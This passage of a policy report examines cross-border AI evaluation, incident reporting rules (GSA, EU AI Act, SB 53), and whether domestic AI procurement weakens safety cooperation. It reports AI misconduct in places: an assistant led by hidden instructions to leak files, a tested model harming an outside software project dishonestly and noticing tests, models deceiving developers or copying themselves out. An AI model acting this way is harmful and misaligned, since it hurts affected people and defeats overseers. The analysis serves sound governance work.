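| Requirements to test against | A shared standard | The importing side's rules | The AI Act | No agreed pass mark |
| Checks on the testers | Inspections by other participants | Approval by public authorities | The Act's requirements or equivalent | No published system |
| What the result covers | A named version | A product or a factory | A system, until it changes substantially | A model that may change within weeks |
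| Practical effect | Helps to win government contracts | Access to the market | Access to the market | Usually none |

AI testing lacks most of these conditions, and a pass mark is probably the hardest to supply. The institutes measure what models can do but have not agreed on how much ability is too much. Without that threshold, an institute can share its measurements but cannot certify that a model has passed.

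Developers also have little reason to want a certificate. Firewall makers pay for Common Criteria tests because some governments will not buy uncertified products. Public buyers could create a similar incentive for AI by asking for a test report that all ten members would recognise, which would make it cheaper for developers to sell in several countries. If each member required its own test, developers would have more reason to object than to cooperate.

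*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a much stronger incentive. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would certify each country's system for regulating advanced AI. Countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. Because the agency would certify whole national systems, governments would not have to argue about individual tests. Belfield expects the plan to take years or decades, and considers it much less attractive if developers find ways to train powerful models without huge concentrations of chips.

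Rost doubts that the nuclear comparison holds, because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but nobody can count a model's abilities in the same way. The objection is strong against any certificate that depends on showing a model is harmless, but weaker against the parts of Belfield's plan that deal with chips and data centres, which inspectors can count.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, makes the more modest proposal that countries coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". Countries could then accept one another's results as evidence without promising to do so, and the arrangement could include China. Open-weight models would be the easiest to start with, since evaluators in Beijing and London could check each other's tests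 of Llama or DeepSeek without asking either developer. But they would have to publish their prompts and logs, which neither government is likely to allow for tests about biological weapons.

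## Whether incident reports cross borders

Testers can only try the situations they think of, so some failures appear only after people start using a model. Other governments may be running the same model, but whether they hear about a failure depends on who has to report it, to whom, and what the recipient is allowed to do with the report.

### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant suggests ten times the right dose of a heart drug. If a nurse gives that dose and the patient falls ill, this is an incident by any definition. If a pharmacist notices the mistake in time, it is a near miss. A vulnerability is a weakness that has not yet caused an incident, such as a phrase that makes the assistant ignore its dose limits but that nobody has typed on a ward.

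People can learn the same lesson from a near miss as from an accident, but most reporting laws apply only after someone has been harmed. Vulnerabilities need more secrecy until someone has fixed them.

A company or researcher can publish an incident report, which makes it available in every country, to attackers as well as officials. Reporting confidentially to a regulator avoids alerting attackers, but the report then normally stays in one country. The regulator's government can share it with another government if the law allows it, the two have a secure channel, and someone decides to send it.

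### What companies have to report

The March 2026 draft of the GSA clause took its definition of an incident from a federal information security law, which covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems, and breaches of security rules. The draft required contractors to file a form with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident. They then had to send daily updates until they had solved the problem. The definition would have covered a hacked chatbot, but probably not one that gave an official dangerously wrong medical advice, because that would not involve a security breach.

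The June draft kept a 72-hour deadline for incidents, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The final clause gives contractors 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause itself, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains. A leak of government data would nearly always count as such a violation. Contractors also have seven days to report any material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful, according to Will. That notice could alert an agency before an incident occurs.

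The March draft did not mention sharing reports with other governments. It also barred officials from disclosing contractors' confidential information, probably including incident reports, unless a law required it. But CISA often issues public warnings jointly with allied agencies, so a technical description of a flaw could still reach other countries without the contractor's name.

The EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models both use the term "serious incident". The term covers cases where an AI system directly or indirectly caused a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The pharmacist's near miss would not qualify because it caused none of these.

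The company that put a high-risk system on the market must report an incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The company has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, 10 if someone has died, or two if critical infrastructure is down. The authority must then notify the European Commission immediately. The EU moved in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules, for most systems until December 2027, so few companies have to follow this procedure yet.

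Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's code of practice gives developers that sign it two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's parameters, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm.

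The Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. So the AI Office could pass a report to Japan under such an agreement, but it would not have to.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the law's categories require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. However, developers may have to report a model before anyone is hurt if it deceives them to get around controls in a way that materially raises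 the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The office may send these reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The law doesn't list foreign governments among the recipients, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without company names. Other countries will be able to learn from it what kinds of incident have occurred, but too late for it to serve as a warning.

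| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | May the recipient pass it abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause, March draft | Confirmed or suspected security incident | 72 hours | CISA and the contracting officer | No provision, and limits on disclosing confidential information |
| GSA clause, final text | Material violation of the clause | 72 hours | Contracting officer | No known provision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, then the Commission | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement |
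| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Only state and federal bodies listed |

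Of these rules, only the EU's send a report across a border automatically, and then only from a member state to Brussels.

### The OECD's common form

Governments that want to share reports also need to describe incidents in the same way. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They include the type of harm, its severity and the AI system involved. The OECD calls an event an incident only if harm resulted, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm. The dose that the pharmacist caught would therefore be a hazard in an OECD report.

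The OECD's reporting framework would help an analyst in Ottawa compare a Korean incident report with a French one, but it is voluntary and provides no channel for sending reports. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents relies on news coverage, so it misses failures that companies and agencies have kept quiet.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting led by French president Emmanuel Macron. Macron announced that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after serious incidents (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

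The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published on Government.nl, commits its signers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and calls rapid alerts essential. But the signers only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about them, and exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadline for an alert, names no office to receive one and does not define a serious incident. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks enforcement power.

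The declaration is broader than the laws above in one respect. It covers cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which would include many near misses. It also covers sharing among companies, among governments, and between the two.

The list of signers changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere.

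Only four of the Network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) are on the longer list. The EU has not signed as an institution, although three of its member states have. The United States has not signed either, though its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta are also missing, according to Stanciuc.

The American absence matters most for closed models, because US officials will often be the first in any government to hear when one fails. OpenAI and Anthropic could still warn the Japanese or French government directly, and officials there can cite the companies' signatures when they ask about failures. Google has made no such promise under the declaration, so a ministry that uses Google's models would have to rely on its contract with the company.

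In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how different organisations would coordinate their response to one. Public health and nuclear safety have firmer arrangements. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak, then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization if it may be an international emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale rates nuclear events from 1 to 7, so that officials in different countries can quickly understand how bad an accident is.

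Mengesha acknowledges that AI failures are harder to classify. A model might copy itself out of its developer's systems and do nothing more, which could be a harmless oddity or the start of something worse. If the threshold for an alert is too low, governments will get false alarms and stop paying attention, but if it is too high, harm can build up unnoticed. Mengesha thinks coordination may improve considerably if each organisation is open about how it would respond, even without legal commitments. On that view, the Paris Call could be useful despite its weak wording if its signers tell one another what would trigger an alert and who would send it.

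### The vulnerability condition in CADA

CADA would discourage cross-border reporting of unexploited vulnerabilities. According to Inside Global Tech, a foreign-controlled provider would have to guarantee that it is not required to report them to foreign authorities. Without that guarantee, it could not reach level 1, the minimum for nearly all cloud services that public bodies buy.

The likely fear is that a government could use such a report to break into European systems before the provider had fixed the flaw. The obvious example is China, which since September 2021 has required makers of network products to report newly found flaws to its industry ministry within two days. Outside researchers believe that its intelligence service can see these reports. A Chinese-owned cloud company serving a French town hall might therefore have to tell the Chinese government about a flaw that gives access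 to the town hall's files.

The condition would exclude a Chinese-controlled provider from nearly all public contracts if that duty applied to its European service. American providers could probably give the guarantee, since the United States has no comparable general duty. The condition still allows reports on attacks that have already happened, because it covers only flaws that nobody has exploited. The EU makes a similar distinction in its Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to tell European authorities about actively exploited flaws within 24 hours.

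Much would remain possible:

- A provider could report a flaw voluntarily, since the guarantee concerns only what it is required to do.
- A foreign intelligence service could find the same flaw itself or buy it from a hacker.
- A German-owned provider with a subsidiary in China would not have to give the guarantee, because it is not foreign-controlled. Only from level 2 would it have to keep such a subsidiary legally and technically separate.
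- Providers assess themselves at level 1, so a false guarantee might go unnoticed.

The condition could also create a problem for safety institutes. Safety researchers might welcome a law from Congress that required American companies to tell CAISI about every serious weakness they find in their AI services, before anyone exploits it. But if the law covered Microsoft's cloud as well as its models, Microsoft could no longer give the guarantee and would lose access to most European public contracts. A narrower law might avoid the conflict, because the Commission excludes the underlying model from its definition of a cloud service.

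A Japanese or British law of this kind would run into the same problem, since the exception for associated countries applies only at level 3. The Parliament and the Council could solve this by exempting reports that go to an allied safety institute, provided the institute uses them only for defence. Anyone outside the institute's government would find it hard to check whether the institute met that condition.

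### One model used in three countries

Suppose an American developer sells the same closed assistant to a benefits agency in Washington, a ministry in Paris and a public agency in Tokyo. An update makes the assistant follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads. On day 0, the developer discovers that a planted instruction has made the assistant send parts of American benefit files to an outsider.

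Under the final GSA clause, the agency's contracting officer must be told of an incident by day 3. CISA would learn of it soon afterwards, because federal agencies must also report security incidents.

In France, the reporting duties depend on whose files leaked. If the files included French personal data, EU data protection law requires the developer to tell the ministry without undue delay, and the ministry then has 72 hours to notify the French data protection authority. The leak might also count as a serious incident under the AI Act, because data protection is a fundamental right, and the AI Office would then learn of it by day 15. If only American files leaked, the ministry has a vulnerability but no incident of its own, and perhaps nobody is required to tell it. The AI Office might still learn of the leak, because the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious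 cybersecurity breaches.

Japan has rules on leaks of personal data, but its AI Promotion Act sets no deadline for reporting AI incidents. If no Japanese file leaked, the agency in Tokyo depends on its contract or the developer's goodwill to learn of the incident.

| Who | Learns by | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| US contracting officer | Day 3 | GSA clause |
| CISA | Soon after the agency | Federal agencies' duty to report |
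| EU AI Office | Day 5 or 15, if the leak qualifies | AI Act and code of practice |
| French ministry | Soon, if French data leaked; otherwise no fixed day | Data protection law or contract |
| Japanese agency | Soon, if Japanese data leaked; otherwise no fixed day | Data protection law or contract |
| UK AISI | No fixed day | Its voluntary agreement with the developer |

If the developer corrects the assistant on its own servers on day 7, users in all three countries get the safer version within hours, whether or not the developer discloses the flaw. But an official in Tokyo who never hears about it has no reason to search the agency's logs for leaks from the week before, and the developer may have missed some.

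### Three national models with the same base

Now suppose that each government has bought from a domestic company. Companies in Washington, Paris and Tokyo have each fine-tuned the same open-weight model, published by a developer in a fourth country, and sell the result under their own names. All three assistants have inherited the model's vulnerability to hidden instructions.

The American company finds a leak on day 0 and tells its contracting officer by day 3. It may assume that its own fine-tuning caused the problem. It fixes its own copy, and the contracting officer records a fault in an American product. The company has no contract with the French and Japanese firms and may not know that they used the same base model. The original developer learns of the leak only if someone reports it, and it couldn't repair the other copies because they run on other companies' servers.

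The delay can be long. Suppose each country working alone would notice such a leak after 90 days on average, and the discoveries are random and independent. With one closed model, a developer that hears from all three customers would learn of the flaw after about 30 days (90 ÷ 3) and could then correct it for everyone. With three national models and no sharing, the first country still finds out after about 30 days, but the last takes 90 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 165 days on average.

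If the first country warned the others at once, all three would know after about 30 days, as with the closed model. Most of the delay therefore comes from the lack of a warning. Having three suppliers makes the warning harder to send, and each supplier still has to make and test its own correction.

If the three models had nothing in common, the other governments would learn little from a flaw in one of them, and would lose less by not hearing about it. National models pose the greatest risk to incident sharing when they look separate but have something in common.

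Any incident report could include the name and version of the base model. An official in Paris could then search for that name without needing to understand the American product. GSA's control rules might make this easier, though that is not their purpose. They give contractors a reason to find out and record whose open-weight model they are using.

The original developer could also publish a warning as soon as it heard of the flaw. The warning would reach Paris and Tokyo the same day, but it would also reach attackers while the other two assistants were still unprotected. To avoid this, software companies usually warn the makers of affected products privately and publish once a fix is ready. This requires knowing who uses their code, and the developer of an open-weight model often has no list of who has built on it.

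Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies file plans in advance for particular emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. Governments could base eligibility for public contracts on the quality of the plans. If France and Japan both asked every supplier for a plan for a flaw in its base model, the suppliers would at least have to work out whom to warn.

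### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

In one case, information about an incident crossed borders publicly. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards, when the model took harmful actions against a real, unrelated software project. The institute says no harm resulted, which makes the event a near miss. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own assessment, which described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

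Few of the duties described above would have required either organisation to report. The GSA clause did not apply, because the model was not working for a US agency. Most of SB 53's categories require harm of a kind the event did not cause, and the model's deception was aimed at outsiders, not at Anthropic. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, although Anthropic might have had to tell the AI Office if the conduct counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice.

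The British report gave other governments more information than a basic notice would have. The institute replayed the scenario with several Claude models and found that the newer ones attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. An institute in Seoul, Ottawa or Beijing could use these findings without a contract with Anthropic or an agreement with Britain.

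Unusually, UK AISI had run the test itself, so it did not need a company to tell it what had happened. It took about three months to publish its report. That is reasonable for a careful investigation, but a government relying on the report would have had no warning in August or September, when it might have been deciding whether to let its own staff use the model.

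## Whether buying at home causes safety cooperation to break up

UK AISI could publish what it learned from Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had let it run the model. About two months after that test, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their new models away from the institute. Governments were also promoting domestic AI at the time, so it is tempting to connect the two. But domestic purchasing can be the culprit only if four claims all hold:

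1. Public buyers prefer domestic AI.
2. Their preference changes which models people use.
3. The change in use narrows access for testing, reliance on foreign results or the sharing of incidents.
4. Safety is worse as a result.

Someone who considers each of the four claims 80% likely, given the ones before it, should consider the whole argument about 41% likely (0.8⁴). Even if the argument fails, cooperation could break up for other reasons.

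### From a preference to a change in use

The best reason to expect governments to prefer domestic AI is that they can lose access to foreign AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that a country that depends on foreign models and cloud platforms may remain formally sovereign but lose practical control over systems central to defence, science and health.

Barczentewicz (2026), in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, gives a reason to doubt that the preference will last. The gap between the leading AI systems and the next-best alternatives is widening, so a ministry that insists on a domestic product may give up more capability each year. That would matter much more to an agency hunting for software flaws than to one summarising letters. The gap is also smaller in some comparisons. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts open-weight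 models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A cautious official could reasonably accept that delay in return for software that nobody abroad can switch off.

The claim that procurement preferences change which models people use is weaker. HFS Research, a consultancy, describes much of what sellers offer as "fantasy sovereign AI", meaning domestic data centres that run American chips, software and models. These satisfy the purchasing rule, but an institute that wants to test the model still has to ask the American developer for access.

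Some rules apply to the model itself. GSA's criteria cover who develops and operates it, and level 3 of CADA would exclude a closed model unless its developer let a European-controlled company run a copy. A government can also change what its staff use without such a rule, as France did with its assistant for state employees. The claim therefore holds for some public buyers, but these examples provide little evidence about the much larger private market.

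### How a change in use could narrow cooperation

Fuelle and Lang, in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, ask whether national priorities for adoption and investment will "leave little room for global collaboration" on testing. This could most plausibly happen if domestic work takes up evaluators' time. Suppose an institute can complete six full evaluations a year, and its government asks it to vet two domestic models for ministries. It then has time for only four foreign models, even though no developer has refused to cooperate. CAISI's work for GSA could have this effect because the centre has a small budget.

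A developer might also become less helpful to a country that stops buying from it, but the lost revenue is probably too small for that. Suppose a country provides 5% of a developer's revenue, a fifth of that comes from public bodies, and a domestic preference takes away half of those public sales. The developer would lose 0.5% of its revenue (5% × 0.2 × 0.5). It would have little reason to give up free testing by skilled outsiders over a loss of that size.

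A government with a stake in a domestic developer may not want its own institute to send bad news about the company abroad. Canada could face this conflict because it belongs to the Network and has agreed to invest in Cohere. There is no sign that it has suppressed anything.

Bengio and colleagues, however, argue that even competitors often have a mutual interest in research on managing AI's risks. Their list of contributors supports this claim, since it includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office. If companies and governments with such different interests can agree on research priorities, a few domestic contracts should not stop allied institutes from talking.

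But Bengio and colleagues make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which is much of what an outside tester of a closed model needs to see. Mutual interest also does not guarantee that anyone will contribute. Mengesha describes preparation for AI failures as a public good that benefits everyone but burdens only the few who slow down or keep spare capacity. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act, whether or not it buys at home.

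### What came first

If purchasing preferences caused the restrictions, the preferences should have come first. The September 2026 episode is a good test because its details are unusually well known. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request to withhold models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An administration official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. Kelly (2026) counts this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

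The administration then reversed its decision, as The Straits Times reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The two countries' institutes had already agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, as described in UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, and that agreement might have been expected to prevent the interruption.

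Britain would also have been a strange target for retaliation over purchasing, since it had signed memoranda with three of the largest American developers. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion British plan, but the official's reason concerned the developers' nationality and would have applied to any foreign tester.

The dates of the other restrictions are less clear-cut.

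| Restriction | A purchasing preference that came before it | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|
| US absent from the Network's joint tests, by July 2025 | M-25-22, published in April 2025 but not applied to tenders until September | CAISI's new mandate |
| Mythos Preview limited to chosen organisations, April 2026 | French military agreement with Mistral, December 2025 | Anthropic's security concerns |
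| Foreigners cut off from Anthropic's top models, 12 June 2026 | CADA, proposed on 3 June | US export controls |
| New models withheld from UK AISI, September 2026 | No British rule comparable to CADA | White House request |

The timing suggests that CADA prompted the export order, which followed nine days later, but the order covered all foreign nationals, including those whose governments had proposed nothing similar. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept a preview version, while the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Later that month the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users, starting with American ones, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026).

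The American case from 2025 is harder to interpret because the same administration wrote the purchasing memorandum and changed CAISI's mission. A government that puts national advantage first may well buy at home and also lose interest in joint testing. The two would then appear together across countries without either causing the other.

There is better evidence that lost access leads countries to buy at home. In July, Saran (2026) used the June order to argue in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain could not rely on its allies and should build more of its own technology. *Locked in*, published in November by the British think tank IPPR, cites both the June and September restrictions as reasons why digital sovereignty has become urgent. The effect could eventually run in both directions if Washington then sees less reason to share with countries that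 buy at home, but so far only the first direction is visible.

### Britain, the EU and Japan

Comparing countries gives a second test. No leading developer of general-purpose models is British-owned. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The EU has Mistral and is considering CADA. Japan subsidises domestic models and is trying them out in government. If buying at home reduced a country's access to American models, Britain should have the best access and the EU the worst.

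In spring 2026, UK AISI evaluated Mythos Preview while the European Commission was still asking for access to it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. CADA had been public for three months by then and had evidently not ended the negotiations over access. Two weeks later, the White House's request to keep new models from Britain became public.

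However, ENISA's access was worse than what UK AISI usually got. It came three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), so Europeans had no chance to find problems before that release.

Japan supports domestic AI models, but its government and several of its banks still gained access to Mythos on 2 June. They were among about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries that Anthropic added that day, according to *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the access was for cyber defence, which is a different purpose from judging whether the model is dangerous.

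The Japanese institute has a narrower relationship with Anthropic than UK AISI does. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) announced a memorandum on exchanging information about evaluation methods. In a presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes its role as supporting public and private efforts, including by examining evaluation methods and creating standards. An institute with that mandate has less use for unreleased models than one whose staff routinely attack them. The British and Japanese arrangements therefore probably differ more because of mandates and staffing than because of purchasing.

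Mythos 5.1 allows the fairest comparison because it was a single model and one decision applied to everyone. Anthropic at first offered it only to a set of American organisations. Britain, the EU and Japan were all left out, despite having very different purchasing policies.

Three cases can't rule out a small effect, and the kinds of access differ. But the EU's main advantage over the other two comes from legislation. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations over the summer. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these events. If it does, the office can demand answers even if European ministries stop buying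 American models.

### Causes unrelated to purchasing

Most of the narrowing has explanations that would still apply if every government bought AI without regard to nationality. The oldest of these is developers' discretion. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) called the arrangements between developers and institutes "fundamentally voluntary and company-dependent". Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos Preview fits that description.

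In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the US administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers may therefore no longer be free to help a foreign institute.

Secrecy limits cooperation even when testing goes ahead. The United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Allied institutes cannot rely on results they are not allowed to read. The secrecy might be connected to purchasing if GSA used the same tests to choose products, but the tests would still be classified for security reasons.

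Changes of government can also break up safety cooperation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 American order, dropped by the next administration, that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government. The order ended in January 2025, before M-25-22 was issued.

The third claim is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Purchasing may take up an institute's time, and it removes a ministry's contractual rights over a product it buys. But none of the known interruptions to testing clearly resulted from a government's decision to buy domestic AI.

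### The case for national choice

Even if the third claim were true, safety would not necessarily be worse, because buying at home has its own safety benefits.

Mengesha gives the best reason to think that less cooperation is dangerous. In experiments based on climate change, players invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When they don't know where the danger threshold lies, joint investment collapses, even among players who want to cooperate. AI has no agreed danger threshold, and governments that keep their test results to themselves will find it harder to agree on one. The comparison is limited because players in these games can't measure the threshold, whereas institutes can at least study where a model becomes dangerous.

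Defenders of buying at home can reply that a public buyer, unlike most institutes, can refuse to buy an untested product. A domestic supplier that depends on government contracts can hardly give up the sale to avoid testing. The government can get this benefit without international sharing as long as it tests competently and the supplier has few other customers.

Sharing safety tests becomes important when a small country buys from a large supplier. Suppose a test costs a developer $2 million and each contract earns it $1 million before that expense. If ten countries each demand their own test, the developer loses $1 million on every contract and declines them all. If all ten accept the same report, the developer spends $2 million on testing and earns $10 million. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further and proposes that democracies form a coalition, use their combined purchasing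 power, and open their markets only to AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. The countries would need to agree on those standards first.

The second benefit is that countries use a variety of models. If three countries use the same model, a serious flaw affects all of them at once, so a model with a 10% chance of failing badly in a year would give them a 10% chance of failing together.

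| What the three countries use | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 10% | 10% |
| Three unrelated models | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three models built on the same base | About 5% | About 19% |

The last row assumes that the common base has a 5% chance of failing and that each country's own changes make up the rest of the risk. In every row, an average of 0.3 countries suffer a failure each year, so variety spreads failures out without reducing them. Spreading them out is valuable if three simultaneous failures are much worse than three separate ones, for instance because no country would have a working system to lend to the others.

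Unrelated models provide this protection even if governments share no information. But few models are completely unrelated. Developers train on much of the same internet text, and a prompt written to break one model's safeguards often works on others. Governments would have to tell one another which base models their suppliers use to find out which row of the table applies to them. A country also needs a tested alternative before it can act on a warning, because switching off its only assistant may be worse than tolerating the flaw.

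Separate evaluators are a third benefit. CEPA reports that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. If each of three institutes has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. But a country gets this lower risk only if the institutes share what they find. Otherwise each government still has a 30% chance of not learning about the flaw, even though the three have paid for three tests.

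The mistakes also have to be independent, and cooperation can make them less so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. Common software makes results easier to compare and saves money, but a bug could mislead every user in the same way. Institutes would do better to share their results while keeping some of their tools and test questions separate. Private evaluators could add more variety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in a dialogue about that summer's meetings generally agreed on the need for independent evaluation beyond the safety institutes.

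Buying at home could make a country safer by giving its government bargaining power over suppliers, and variety among AI systems could make simultaneous failures less likely. Several institutes catch more mistakes than one only if they share their findings. A government could in principle have all three benefits, but a purchasing rule that blocked the sharing of results would remove the third benefit without improving security.

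### Accepting an ally's evaluation in a tender

*Looking ahead* (2025), a University of Oxford study of the EU's AI Office and UK AISI, contains the closest published proposal for using allied evaluations. It suggests that the two bodies align how they set and measure risk thresholds, so that each can recognise the other's measurements. The study does not cover public tenders, but a buyer could use the same approach.

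For example, a French ministry might require every bidder to submit a recent evaluation from any member of the Network. The report would have to be detailed enough for French experts to check it. The ministry could then apply its own pass mark, since the institutes have not agreed on one. It could also keep its rules on foreign control, because the evaluation would not cover ownership.

EU procurement law already works in a similar way for ordinary certificates. A buyer that asks for a certificate from a particular testing body must also accept one from an equivalent body. To extend this to AI, someone would have to decide which institutes are equivalent. Institutes would also have to write reports for individual products, which most do not do, and developers would have to let buyers read them.

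Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal points partly in the opposite direction. They want UK AISI to help define "sovereign assurance" for critical infrastructure, meaning testing by domestic firms that meet a high standard. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies, would certify the firms. The plan would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and it would extend the domestic preference from AI products to the firms that test them.

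Excluding foreign testers makes sense for a few systems, such as software that controls the electricity grid, where a tester learns secrets an enemy could use. For an AI office assistant, there is little reason to exclude a competent French or Japanese tester. The Accreditation Service already takes part in international arrangements under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work, so Britain could admit allied firms to the less sensitive part of the market without setting up anything new.

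### Contract terms that let results travel

A ministry may learn something important about a model but have no right to tell anyone. The simplest remedy is a contract clause that lets the buyer send safety findings to named allied institutes. Nobody seems to have published a template for such a clause. ACT (2026), an association of small technology companies, made the closest request when it asked GSA to disclose how it would evaluate suppliers' models against the government's principles on unbiased AI. That disclosure would inform suppliers about the method but would not give foreign institutes any results.

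A workable clause would cover the model's version and settings as well as the finding. It should give the supplier a short period to fix a dangerous flaw before the details go abroad, and let the buyer remove government data and trade secrets. The receiving institute would have to promise confidentiality. Suppliers would object less if the clause excluded ordinary performance scores, which competitors would want to see.

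The institutes would then have to agree on what information they want to receive. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reported that in February the Network still had to discuss what information evaluators should share. The guidance the Network completed in July covers which records to keep but does not oblige anyone to share them.

Mengesha would add a financial incentive. Organisations could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when an agreed trigger occurred. In procurement, a supplier might forfeit its bond for failing to warn its other public customers about a known flaw. The parties would have to define the trigger precisely to avoid arguing during an emergency over whether it had occurred.

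### Exemptions for safety reporting

Rules against foreign control can accidentally penalise developers that are subject to foreign safety oversight. GSA's June draft favoured models if no foreign government could demand their sensitive operational details, but the EU's AI Office can demand technical documents and even source code. Read literally, the criterion could count against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because the companies obey European safety law. A contracting officer is unlikely to apply it that way, but a competitor could make that argument in a bid protest. CADA's condition on vulnerability reports raises a similar problem.

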